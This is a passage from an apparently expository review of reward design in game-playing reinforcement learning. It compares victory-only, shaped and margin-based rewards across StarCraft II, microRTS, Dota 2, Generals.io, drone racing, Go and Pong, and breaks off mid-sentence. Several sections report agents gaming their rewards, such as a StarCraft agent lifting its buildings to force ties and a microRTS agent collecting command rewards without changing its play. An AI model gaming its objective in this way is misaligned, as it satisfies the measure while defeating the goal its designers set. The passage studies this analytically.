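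Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they replaced the actual final score with the judge's estimate of the final position. In the last turns of full games, the judge's ranking had a correlation of almost 0.8 with the real one. But when its estimate was the only reward in games with 40 turns left, the agent did not improve, and its training score fell by about 0.1 points per round of training. With the real final score, it rose by about 1 point per round. The comparison is not exact, because the agent trained on the judge's estimate started from the untrained model, while the agent trained on the real score had already completed the 20-turn phase.

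The judge's forecasts also needed updating as the agent improved. An agent that beats all four reference positions gets the highest possible value whether it beats them narrowly or easily, so further improvement can't raise its value. Liu and colleagues therefore made new references from recent games after every four training updates, and adopted them only if the resulting forecasts still ranked other recent games reasonably well. In one run, changing only the references turned a slow decline in the agent's results into a slow rise.

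A proxy can still work well for some time before the correlation fails. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reports that two small language models improved both their average NetHack score and their progress on the BALROG measure when trained on changes in the score, using ready-made skills such as exploring and fighting. One of them, Qwen-3.5-4B, raised its average score from 216 to 675 and its BALROG progress from 1.5% to 4.4%. At this level, killing monsters and reaching new floors raise the score and are also what a beginner needs to learn. Winning games usually end with at least a few hundred thousand points, so the experiment tested the score only at the very bottom of its range.

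## Experiments: rewarding only victory versus rewarding intermediate gains

The most direct way to test a reward's effect is to train two agents that differ only in their reward and compare how often they win. Few experiments are this clean, because an agent rewarded only for victory may need a longer time horizon, easier early games or more computing power before it learns anything, and each of these can also affect the result.

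### Agents that never won

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) compared two rewards on the full game of StarCraft II, in which a player must gather resources, raise an army and destroy all the opponent's buildings. Some agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Others received the change in the game's own score at each step. This score adds up a player's unspent resources, research, units and buildings, so mining raises it, losing units lowers it, and spending resources on an army leaves it unchanged. It is not zero-sum, because it does not count what the opponent has.

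The agents played against the game's easiest built-in opponent, and a game with no winner after 30 minutes counted as a tie. Vinyals and colleagues trained 100 agents for each method, each with randomly chosen settings. Even the best agents did not learn to win a single game under either reward.

Most agents trained on the score kept their starting workers mining and built nothing else. The most successful agent trained on results used an ability of the Terrans, a StarCraft faction, to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of range. The opponent then struggled to win in time, and the agent received a reward of 0 instead of −1. So a reward for victory alone can also produce passive play if the agent is still too weak to win.

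The agents trained on the score resembled the hoarder in the strategy game with gold and soldiers, but they hoarded badly. Building more workers speeds up mining and doesn't lower the score, so an agent that did this would have earned more. In a smaller test that rewarded only the resources collected, just one agent learned to build more workers. It averaged 3,978, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player. The agents' passivity was therefore at least partly a failure to learn, and the experiment doesn't show how a competent agent would play for score.

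*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes agents that learned to win with a hierarchical design that separates broad decisions from detailed ones. Against a weak built-in opponent, a reward for winning or losing worked about as well as a hand-designed reward. At difficulty level 7, the win/loss reward did relatively poorly, probably because an agent early in training rarely beats an opponent that strong. When agents were trained on StarCraft's own score, their score and win rate did not always rise together. An agent could miss its best chance to attack the enemy base while raising its score, especially against weak opponents, perhaps because an early attack is often enough to beat them.

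Fighting games are much shorter, but according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), standard methods could not learn to play them well from wins and losses alone either.

### Rewards for giving orders

MicroRTS is a small strategy game made for research. Workers gather resources and construct buildings, which produce more workers and soldiers. Researchers usually train agents on shaped rewards, in which the rewards for intermediate events can be large compared with the reward for victory.

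*Action Guidance* (2020) uses such a reward to train a helper for an agent that learns only from the true goal. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) uses one to train agents for the full game. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train agents that follow commands. The table compares some of the reward values.

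| Reward function | Win | Resource harvested | Combat unit | Attack order | Attack orders that earn as much as a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Action Guidance* | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| *Gym-μRTS* | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Leenders and colleagues | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 17 |

In the oldest of these reward functions, producing one combat unit earns more than winning the game. All three reward the agent for ordering an attack, whether or not the attack does any damage. In *Gym-μRTS*, for example, an attack takes five frames to finish, but the agent receives its reward on the first. *Gym-μRTS* acknowledges that agents can earn more from other useful behaviour than from winning, and therefore reports wins and losses separately from the training reward.

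Leenders and colleagues also warn that their reward may not rank policies in the same order as win rate does. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the reward is almost certainly hackable. Even so, an ordinary agent trained on it won at least 96% of its decided games against nine of twelve opponents, including the winners of the 2020, 2021 and 2024 microRTS competitions. Attacking the enemy is also how a player wins, which may be why the agent did more than give orders. But it won only 1% of its games against the 2023 competition winner. We don't know whether the extra rewards held it back, because nobody trained a comparable agent on victory alone.

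Leenders and colleagues trained a second agent with the same game reward plus extra rewards for following commands. For example, when told to attack, the agent earned a reward if its army spent enough of its time near enemy targets. By the end of training, the agent met this condition about 79% of the time. They then froze the agent and compared games in which they told it to attack with games in which they told it to defend. The army's average position was 46.3% of the way to the enemy base under the attack command and 46.9% under the defend command. The agent had been earning rewards for aggressiveness without attacking any more than it would have anyway.

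### Dota 2 with a reward for the result alone

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 from a shaped reward with about twenty components. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller experiment in which an agent received a reward only for the result of the game. The paper rates agents on the TrueSkill scale, where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. A hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254.

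The agent trained on results alone reached a skill rating of 155. This surprised Berner and colleagues, because an agent at that level consistently beat the hand-written program. But it needed far more experience than agents with the shaped reward. After watching its games, they judged that it was weaker early in a game and had learned to coordinate fights later on. The credit assignment problem probably explains the difference.

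The experiment also changed the time horizon. The agents with the shaped reward had a discount factor of 0.9993, while the agent rewarded only for the result had one of 0.99996. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps, so at the start of the game, a win at the end is discounted to less than a millionth of its full value with the lower factor and to about 45% with the higher one. If Berner and colleagues had kept the usual discount factor, the agent could hardly have learned anything about the opening.

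Lengthening the horizon was reasonable, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret. In a separate test, Berner and colleagues gave an already skilled agent a longer horizon and its win rate rose, so the change could have helped the agent trained on results. It could also have slowed that agent's early learning, because an agent that considers a whole hour of play must divide the credit for a win among many more actions. Training another agent with the shaped reward and the longer horizon would have helped to separate the effect of the reward from that of the horizon.

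Luck may also have affected the comparison. Four training runs with the shaped reward and identical settings differed by only about 2 TrueSkill points, but Berner and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat every experiment and describe only one run that rewarded results alone. Runs of that kind may vary more, because early progress depends on how soon the agent happens to discover something that wins.

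### Two studies of Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid. In a two-player match, each player has a base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Territory and captured castles produce soldiers, and players see only their own cells and those next to them. Two studies of this game, which share two authors, reached different conclusions about rewarding only victory.

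In the earlier study, Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate strong human players, using 16,320 recorded games. They then improved it through self-play, with and without a shaped reward based on the potential

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each term compares the agent's holdings with the opponent's on a scale from −1 to 1, and is 0 when they are equal. Adding this reward does not change the best policy, according to the shaping theorem.

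Without shaping, the agent soon spent most of its time massing an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. The shaped agent built up an advantage before attacking and took fewer unnecessary risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped agent.

That percentage probably overstates the general advantage of shaping. Both agents also played 2,000 games against the original imitation agent. The unshaped agent won 68.8% of them and the shaped agent 73.6%, a much smaller difference. The shaped agent may have been especially good at beating an opponent that attacked too much.

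*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained an agent from a random policy, with only a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings of the public two-player ladder. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the community regards as the best of all time. It also beat the best agent from the 2025 study in 22 of 23 games, and lost the other because of a connection failure.

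At the start of training, the two bases were only two to six cells apart, so even an unskilled agent sometimes captured the enemy general. The training program moved the bases further apart once the agent could win 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. Straka and colleagues explain that training at the full distance from the start was not effective. Starting with the bases close together gave the agent early successes, which designers often use shaped rewards to provide, while still rewarding only victory.

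Straka and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of the two rewards, using smaller boards and a smaller network. They trained four agents with the reward for results alone and four with added potential-based shaping rewards for land and army. The agents with shaping were slightly behind at first, but after 24 hours they led by an average of 150 Elo points (a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of games). After 48 hours the lead had fallen to about 90 points, and the best agent without shaping had a higher rating than two of the four agents with it.

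In both studies, shaping gave a clear advantage when training was short. The 71.9% win rate in the 2025 study corresponds to a lead of about 160 Elo points, similar to the lead after 24 hours in the 2026 study. It remains unclear why an agent without shaping went on to become superhuman in 2026, while self-play without shaping got stuck in an exploitable style in 2025.

More computing power is the most likely explanation. The best agent of 2025 trained for 36 hours on one graphics processor, which would be about 450 million steps at the 3,500 steps per second that Straka and Schmid measured for their simulator. The agents in the controlled comparison had played about 1.3 billion steps after 24 hours and 2.6 billion after 48, and the final agent of 2026 played about 40 billion. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to keep shrinking as training continues, and the fall from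 150 to 90 points fits this. But they did not run the comparison for longer than 48 hours or train a shaped version of the final agent.

The starting policy could also matter. The 2025 agents began by imitating people, and Straka and Schmid describe the imitation agent as narrow and easily exploited. Self-play may have built on its flaws. But all eight agents in the controlled comparison began from random play, and shaping still helped, so shaping's early advantage doesn't depend on starting with human games. It is less clear whether the excessive aggressiveness does, since Straka and colleagues don't report how often the agents without shaping attacked.

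Finally, the training methods differed. The 2026 agent used a different kind of neural network, which received more information about earlier play. It trained only on the quarter of its decisions whose results differed most from its forecasts. In a separate test, agents that similarly skipped some of their less informative decisions were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger after 24 hours than agents that trained on all their decisions, mostly because they completed more rounds of training in that time. This gain is roughly as large as the early benefit of shaping. Playing with an average of the network's recent weights also added an average of 65 points after the first few thousand rounds. A researcher who compared only the finished agents of 2025 and 2026 could easily attribute these gains to the reward.

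### Racing against an opponent

In the Generals.io studies, every agent learned against an opponent, and only the reward differed. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) varied both the reward and whether there was an opponent. Small drones learned in simulation to fly through a series of gates, either alone or against another learning drone.

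The dense reward gave a drone points at every step for getting closer to the next gate. When two drones trained together, it also gave points for gaining ground on the other drone. The reward that Pasumarti and colleagues call sparse gave a drone 10 points for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap in the lead. All the sparse-reward drones also lost points for crashing and for turning too sharply.

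The drones trained alone flew on two tracks, each with and without obstacles. They made 50 attempts at three laps on each track, with the following results.

| Track | Dense reward: runs completed | Dense reward: average lap | Sparse reward: runs completed | Sparse reward: average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
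| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

The dense reward produced faster drones on courses without obstacles, but drones trained on it could not complete a single lap when obstacles were present. The obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it, and the dense reward penalised every step away. Ignoring discounting, the rewards for flying back towards the gate cancel these penalties, as they would with a potential-based reward. The dense reward therefore made the detour hard to discover, though not a bad choice overall.

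Pasumarti and colleagues raced the four kinds of drone against each other. The drones trained on the sparse reward with an opponent won an average of 91.17% of their races against the other three kinds on four tracks, with 50 races for each pairing. The average is this high partly because the drones trained on dense rewards failed to get round the tracks with obstacles. The results without obstacles are more informative. The drone trained on the sparse reward with an opponent beat the one trained alone on the dense reward in all 50 races on the figure-eight track and in 42 of 50 on the complex track.

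The sparse competitive drone's weakest results were also on the figure-eight track, where it won 62% of races against the sparse-reward drone trained alone and 66% against the dense-reward drone trained with an opponent. Some of these rivals flew erratically or collided with it, and training against a competent opponent had not prepared it for that. The same problem appeared with real drones, where it crashed twice while clearly ahead of a badly flying rival.

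The effect of competition is easiest to isolate for the sparse reward, because the two sparse-reward methods differed only in whether there was an opponent. A drone flying alone gains from flying faster mainly by reaching more gates in the time available. With an opponent, a slightly slower drone can lose half the reward at every gate and the whole lap bonus. For the dense reward, adding an opponent also meant adding a reward for gaining ground. Together, these changes did not improve the results and often made them worse.

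The competitive drones also changed their flying according to the opponent. On the complex track, one averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active rival, but 5.3 after the rival had crashed. In a race with real drones, the leader flew wide into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues also report overtaking, although the sparse reward has no term for blocking or overtaking. Their examples show that the drones could learn to block an opponent, but they did not count how often this happened.

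The sparse reward gives points for progress as well as victory, so these results don't directly support rewarding only victory. On the complex track, which has six gates, a drone that trails for the whole lap still earns 30 points, while the leader earns 110. The reward also isn't zero-sum, because the drones earn 140 points between them if both complete the lap, but about 110 if the trailing drone crashes before the first gate. A drone with no chance of winning therefore still gains by continuing to fly, and a beginner has a reward to learn from before it can win. The experiment supports rewarding a few clear steps towards the finish, with a large bonus for reaching them ahead of the opponent.

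### Many games, few training runs

After training two agents, researchers can have them play thousands of games and measure very accurately which is stronger. Straka and Schmid's result of 71.9% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but that margin applies only to the two agents they trained. Another pair trained with the same two rewards could produce quite a different result, because training starts from random weights and each agent learns from different games.

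In the 2026 Generals.io study, the measured effect of shaping varied widely. The study trained eight agents in four pairs, with both agents in a pair sharing the same random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. After 48 hours, the shaped agents' leads over their partners were +2, −1, +152 and +219 Elo points. The average lead was 93 points, but with only four pairs, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −80 to +270. A researcher who trained only one pair could have concluded that shaping makes no difference or that it makes a very large one.

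Agents trained with the same reward can reach very different ratings. In the test of which decisions to learn from, Straka and colleagues trained five agents with the settings they later used for the final agent. After 24 hours of training, the agents' ratings ranged from 1,669 to 2,133. This 464-point difference is about three times the average benefit of shaping after the same amount of training.

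Repeated training takes a lot of computation, and most of the other studies did less of it. Leenders and colleagues trained each of their two agents once and say that their statistical tests don't cover the variation between runs. Pasumarti and colleagues show training curves from three runs for two of their four methods. When a method trained two drones together, the researchers raced only the one that had earned more reward, which gave these methods a slight advantage over training a single drone. Vinyals and colleagues trained far more agents, but each had different settings, and none of them won.

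A single successful training run can still show that something is possible. The Dota 2 agent and the 2026 Generals.io agent both learned long, complicated games without any reward for intermediate gains. A failed run is much weaker evidence that something is impossible. In 2017, agents trained on wins and losses could not beat StarCraft II's easiest opponent. A year later, agents with a different design, trained with the same kind of reward, did well against weak opponents.

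## Experiments in Go: playing to win versus playing for a larger margin

In the board game Go, the player with more points at the end wins. This differs from StarCraft and Generals.io, where resources and land help a player win, but a player with more of them can still lose. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid. At the end, each scores a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, for moving second.

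Maximising the expected margin differs from maximising the chance of winning. Suppose a program must choose between two moves. Move A wins by 1 point with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses by 1, so its expected margin is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Move B wins by 20 with probability 0.70 and otherwise loses by 10, so its expected margin is 14 − 3 = 11. A program that maximises the expected margin picks B and loses 30% of the time instead of 5%.

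Playing to win and playing for a larger margin conflict because programs are uncertain how a game will end. Go is a two-player zero-sum game under either reward, so the strategy that guarantees the largest margin also wins whenever a player can force a win. But programs can't calculate a full game of Go to the end, so they have to average over possible continuations, and a few huge wins can raise the average margin more than many narrow ones.

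### Early programs that simulated games

In the 2000s, some Go programs began to judge moves by playing out thousands of partly random games and averaging the results. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known version of this method, gradually devotes more of its simulations to the moves that have done well so far. The programmer has to choose which result to average. The obvious options are the final margin, or a score of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

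Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes Crazy Stone, an influential early program that averaged the score. It won a computer tournament on the small 9×9 board and beat Indigo, another simulation-based program, in 61% of 100 games. Against GNU Go, its win rate rose from 25% to 36% as its thinking time rose from 4 to 16 minutes per game. A program that played for score could therefore compete with other programs of its day. But Crazy Stone differed from its opponents in many ways, so these matches do not show whether it would have done better by counting wins.

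Later programs mostly counted wins. In a mailing-list message titled *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, after the paper it discusses, Sheppard (2019) recalls that these programs outperformed those that maximised the margin, because a few big wins did not make up for many narrow defeats. In partly random simulations, almost any position can produce a huge win or a huge loss. Sheppard gives no match results, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

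The advantage of playing to win does not carry over to every game. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of a search program in Carcassonne, a tile-laying game that, like Go, is won on points. Both versions used 400 simulations and differed only in whether they averaged the margin or the win-or-loss result. The version that averaged the margin won 48–2 when it moved second and 45–4 when it moved first. One likely reason is that a margin carries more information than a win or a loss, which matters when a program has few simulations to learn from.

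### Giving points away

When a program that counts only wins is far ahead, nearly every move wins, so it rates a move that gives up 3 points as highly as one that keeps them. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first played Go at a superhuman level, gave up points this way late in games and often won by small margins.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI*, trace the problem to a reward that is the same for a win by half a point as for a win by 50. They model the probability of winning as

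1 / (1 + e^(−βm))

where m is the player's expected lead after komi and β is larger when the result is more settled. With β = 1, going from half a point behind to half a point ahead raises the probability from 38% to 62%. Going from 7 points ahead to 8 raises it only from 99.91% to 99.97%, a difference that the program's own errors can easily hide.

The victory reward does not penalize a program for wasting points if it still wins. But Sheppard argues that wasting points sometimes leads to unnecessary defeats, because simulations are less reliable at distinguishing a win from a loss when the lead is small.

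The same curve is flat for a player who is far behind. This happens in handicap games, where the stronger player gives the weaker one free stones or extra points at the start. The stronger program then estimates a similarly low chance of winning for every move, so its choice becomes nearly arbitrary.

Programmers responded with dynamic komi, which adds or subtracts imaginary points during play. Suppose a program is 40 points behind and loses almost all its simulated games. If it credits itself with 38 points, roughly half of those games count as wins, and it can again distinguish better moves from worse ones. It reduces the credit as its opponent makes mistakes. A program that is far ahead instead subtracts points from its own score. Sheppard describes versions that adjust the komi when the share of simulated wins leaves a range such as 40% to 60%. In *MCTS se sdílením informací*, a thesis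 on the Go program Pachi, Baudiš reports that dynamic komi improved Pachi's performance against other programs.

The imaginary points have to be temporary, because a program that always adds 38 points to its own score counts a 37-point defeat as a win, just like a real one. Another remedy avoids this problem by keeping the real result and using the margin mainly to choose between moves that win about equally often. In the version Sheppard describes, the result of a simulated game gets 90% of the weight and an S-shaped function of the margin gets 10%.

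### KataGo's bounded score term

KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play, gives the margin more weight. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that prompted Sheppard's message, defines the value of a finished game as

±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, x is the final margin, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. Before choosing each move, KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the final margin.

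The arctangent flattens for large margins, so the second term stays between −c and c. On a full 19×19 board, with c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, move A in the earlier example has an average value of about 0.92 and move B about 0.53. KataGo's formula therefore ranks move A higher because it wins more often, even though its expected margin is far smaller.

The margin still matters in close decisions. Near x₀, one more point adds about 0.017 to the utility, as much as a 0.8 percentage point increase in the probability of winning. Updating x₀ keeps the curve steep around KataGo's predicted score. If x₀ stayed at zero, an extra point would add much less when the program was already 30 points ahead.

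Another participant in the mailing-list discussion suggested that playing for score would encourage more aggressive and dangerous moves. Sheppard replied that the method is "risk-averse" because it gives a program a reason to keep its points rather than gamble for more. The example supports Sheppard's view when a program is choosing between a safe narrow win and a risky large one, but Wu did not measure how often KataGo attacked.

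*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that adding the score objective sped up learning as far as Wu had tested it. It also let KataGo play reasonably in handicap games without other special methods. The paper's controlled tests give weaker support for the effect on strength, because none removed only the score term.

The closest test removed KataGo's predictions of the final score and of who would own each place on the board. After about two days of training, this version was rated 1,139 Elo, compared with 1,329 for the full program. Wu explains the benefit of these predictions in terms of credit assignment. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, its wrong prediction about who would own that corner identifies the mistake more precisely than the loss alone. A program can get this benefit from learning to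 predict the score even if it plays only to win.

KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's superhuman program, in 239 of 400 games after using roughly a fiftieth as much training computation. Many improvements contributed to this result, so it shows only that a bounded score term is compatible with very strong play. Wu does not compare KataGo's winning margins with and without the term.

Strong results in self-play do not make a program unexploitable, even when its reward is mainly for winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that specially trained opponents won over 97% of games against KataGo despite playing Go badly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including further training against such attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

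### SAI and the price of a larger margin

SAI, a program based on Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, allows a more direct comparison. For every position, its network estimates both the expected lead and β, so the program can calculate its chance of winning with any number of bonus or penalty points. To teach it about uneven positions, the researchers sometimes restarted a training game from the middle, with komi changed to make the game even. The network still learned only from who won under the chosen komi.

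*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019), a second paper on the program, tested it on a 9×9 board. During play, SAI could apply an imaginary handicap, which treated its lead as smaller than it was. A full handicap made every position count as even, so the program tried to win every point. A half handicap moved its estimated chance of winning halfway to 50%. SAI could also average its estimated chance of winning over a range of handicaps.

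The researchers tried each setting with three strong networks, which played 200 games per colour against each opponent. The weaker opponent was an earlier SAI network, better than a strong amateur but below professional level. The equal opponent was the same network as the one being tested, but playing only to win. The table gives the averages when SAI played White. Margins are averages over the games SAI won.

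| Imaginary handicap | Wins against weaker opponent | Winning margin | Wins against equal opponent | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| None to half | 96.8% | 12.3 | 61.8% | 11.4 |
| None to full | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% | 13.6 |
| Half to full | 85.2% | 28.9 | 50.8% | 16.5 |
| Full | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% | 15.5 |

Against the weaker opponent, SAI more than doubled its winning margin while winning almost as often. Against an equal opponent, the same setting reduced its win rate by 12 percentage points, probably because that opponent punished more of the risks it took. Moves A and B show how this happens. With an imaginary handicap of 5 points, A never counts as a win, while B does 70% of the time.

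Playing for margin did even more harm when SAI started at a disadvantage. As Black against an equal opponent, it won 30% of games when it played only to win, 11.5% with imaginary handicaps from none to full, and 0.5% with imaginary handicaps from half to full. When SAI was behind, the handicap became a bonus, so it overestimated its chances and misjudged the risks it needed to take.

Morandin and colleagues fixed most of this problem by letting SAI play for margin only when it was ahead. Black's win rate recovered to 28.7% when SAI used the half-to-full setting only if its estimated chance of winning was above 70%. Its average winning margin was 17.0 points, compared with 11.1 when it played only to win. Playing for margin still lowered White's win rate from 69.2% to 60.0%.

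Overestimating its chances sometimes helped SAI recover from a very bad start. When the weaker opponent began with two stones on the board and White had a komi of 6.5, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games when playing only to win. They won 12.0% and 22.5% with a moderate imaginary bonus, which made them overestimate their chances. The third network did not improve noticeably, and the effect was inconsistent at smaller disadvantages.

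The researchers also checked the complaint that AlphaGo wasted points. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so they used Leela Zero instead. Two strong amateurs examined 20 wins by Leela Zero and 20 by SAI without knowing which program had played which game. Both programs had played White against the same weaker opponent, with handicaps ranging from none to full. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no wasteful moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

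The difference in margins between Leela Zero and SAI probably comes mainly from their objectives rather than from other differences between the programs. When SAI played only to win, its average margin against this opponent was 7.5 points, close to Leela Zero's.

### Training on the margin alone

KataGo and SAI both learned to estimate the chance of winning. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) instead trained a version of Leela Zero to predict the final margin on a 9×9 board. Its search chose moves by expected margin rather than expected wins. A newly trained network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them, so the researchers still selected networks for winning.

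The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. After 1.4 million games of self-play, its rating was about 1,500 Elo points below SAI's after a comparable number of games, which by the Elo formula means it would win about one game in 5,600. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the study's authors, although it had been clearly ahead several times.

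Some of the rating gap may have other causes. SAI's network received extra information about stones close to capture and trained on games with varied komi. The study also describes only one training run on the margin. Still, the program made mistakes that a margin reward would encourage. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its lead instead of accepting a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result, but this is harder to attribute to the reward, since a good sacrifice raises the final margin too.

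Pasqualini and colleagues call the program's style "direct and aggressive". They based this judgement on 15 games against one person rather than on a count of attacks, and they did not compare the program with a matching one trained only to win.

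## Experiments: making the same game more or less competitive

To test how competition affects an agent's style of play, an experimenter has to keep a game's rules fixed and vary how much the players' rewards conflict. Several studies tried this, but only one, on Pong, varied that conflict alone, by changing how much one player gains when the other loses. The others changed the reward for attacking, the penalty for waiting or the supply of resources, any of which can make agents more aggressive without making their rewards zero-sum.

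### Nine rewards for Pong

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained pairs of agents to play Pong under rewards that differed only in ρ, the reward for scoring a point. The reward for conceding one was always −1.

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

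At ρ = +1 the rewards are zero-sum. At ρ = −1 both players lose 1 whenever the ball goes out, so they have the same interest in keeping it in play.

For values from 0 to 1, ρ equals α, the share of the opponent's reward that an agent subtracts from its own. Suppose a player loses 1 for conceding and gets nothing for scoring. When it scores, its opponent's reward is −1, and subtracting a share α of that gives the player +α. At ρ = 0, then, a player's reward depends only on its own losses, while at ρ = 1 it gains as much from scoring as it loses from conceding. A negative ρ makes each player share the other's losses.

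Each pair trained for 12.5 million steps and then played ten games. The table gives the averages for all nine values. A serve takes a little over 400 frames if the agent never chooses to serve and only its occasional random actions restart the game.

| ρ | Sum of rewards per point | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
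| +0.75 | −0.25 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | −0.75 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | −1 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | −1.25 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | −1.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | −2 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The zero-sum agents served quickly, hit many shots off the walls and finished a point in about seven hits. The fully cooperative agents averaged about 655 hits per point and almost never used the walls. In some rallies, both cooperative agents moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight back and forth. Staying at the edge helped because a random action could then move a paddle in only one direction.

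Most of this contrast comes from the lower half of the table, where the players share each other's losses. Moving from rewards that penalize only a player's own losses (ρ = 0) to zero-sum rewards (ρ = 1) had smaller effects. Agents served much sooner, but wall bounces rose only from 0.78 to 0.87 per hit, and rallies became longer. Rallies were shortest at ρ = 0 and 0.25, not at the most competitive setting. Agents at 0.75 played almost the same way as those at 1, so play did not change sharply when the rewards summed to exactly zero.

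The change was not smooth, since wall bounces peaked at ρ = 0.25, where the reward for scoring was a quarter the size of the penalty for conceding. Wall bounces are also an uncertain measure of attack. They slowly became rarer as agents training at ρ = 1 improved, so some angled shots may have been left over from unskilled play.

Considering only the next point, an agent gains by serving if it expects to win that point with a probability above 1/(1 + ρ). This threshold is one half at ρ = 1, two thirds at 0.5 and four fifths at 0.25. When ρ is 0 or below, even a certain win brings no gain, and the agents did stop choosing to serve. The agents at 0.25 still served deliberately some of the time, although equal players would win only about half their points, possibly because the networks overestimated their rewards. In the zero-sum game, where two equal players should expect a reward of about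 0, Tampuu and colleagues found that both networks predicted rewards near 0.5 in most situations.

The published margins of error measure variation across the ten games, not across repeated training runs. At ρ = −1 the spread is 543 hits around an average of 655, because agents only sometimes settled into a rally that could go on indefinitely. The peak at 0.25 could be an effect of the reward or a peculiarity of one training run.

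### A survival game that rewarded a truce

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) introduces a game modelled on "battle royale" video games, in which players fight until one remains. Agents move around a walled room, pick up items that restore health, and can strike anything within a short reach. They lose health while outside a circular safe zone, which shrinks until it disappears, so no agent can survive forever.

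Fanti trained agents under three levels of "competitiveness", first one-on-one and then in two teams of two.

| Level | Rewards | Game ends when | One against one | Two against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 per step alive | Everyone is dead | Attacked opponents in reach | Attacked opponents in reach |
| Medium | +1 per step alive, −1 per step dead | One side is left | Spared each other | Attacked opponents in reach |
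| High | As medium, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | One side is left | Mixed | Attacked opponents in reach |

None of the agents learned to hunt. The low-level duellists struck almost any opponent that came within reach, but didn't go looking for one. At the medium level, Fanti trained duellists with and without breakable boxes in the room. Those without boxes struck constantly at empty space and almost stopped striking when an opponent came close, while those with boxes struck only when a box was in reach. At the high level, some games ended in an early kill. In others, the agents never met and died when the zone closed, or one wandered out of the zone by mistake.

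The rewards explain the truce at the medium level. With two agents, the first death ended the game. An agent that killed the other therefore lost the 1 point per step it would have earned by playing on, and finished only about 1 point ahead, with no further reward for finishing first. Both agents earned more the longer both stayed alive, so their interests were almost identical, much as they were in cooperative Pong. Despite its label, the medium level was in practice less competitive than the low level, where the killer could go on collecting rewards and no longer had to share the health items.

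In the team games, killing one opponent did not end the game, because that opponent's teammate was still alive. This may be why the medium-level teams never learned to spare each other. Fanti also suggests that a team lost little when one member died, because teammates shared one reward.

At the high level the rewards for killing and dying do cancel, so this part of the reward is zero-sum. Fanti attributes the lack of fighting to a kill reward that was too small compared with the rewards for staying alive. The discount factor of 0.99 makes it possible to say how small. An agent that survives for T steps and then kills its opponent earns

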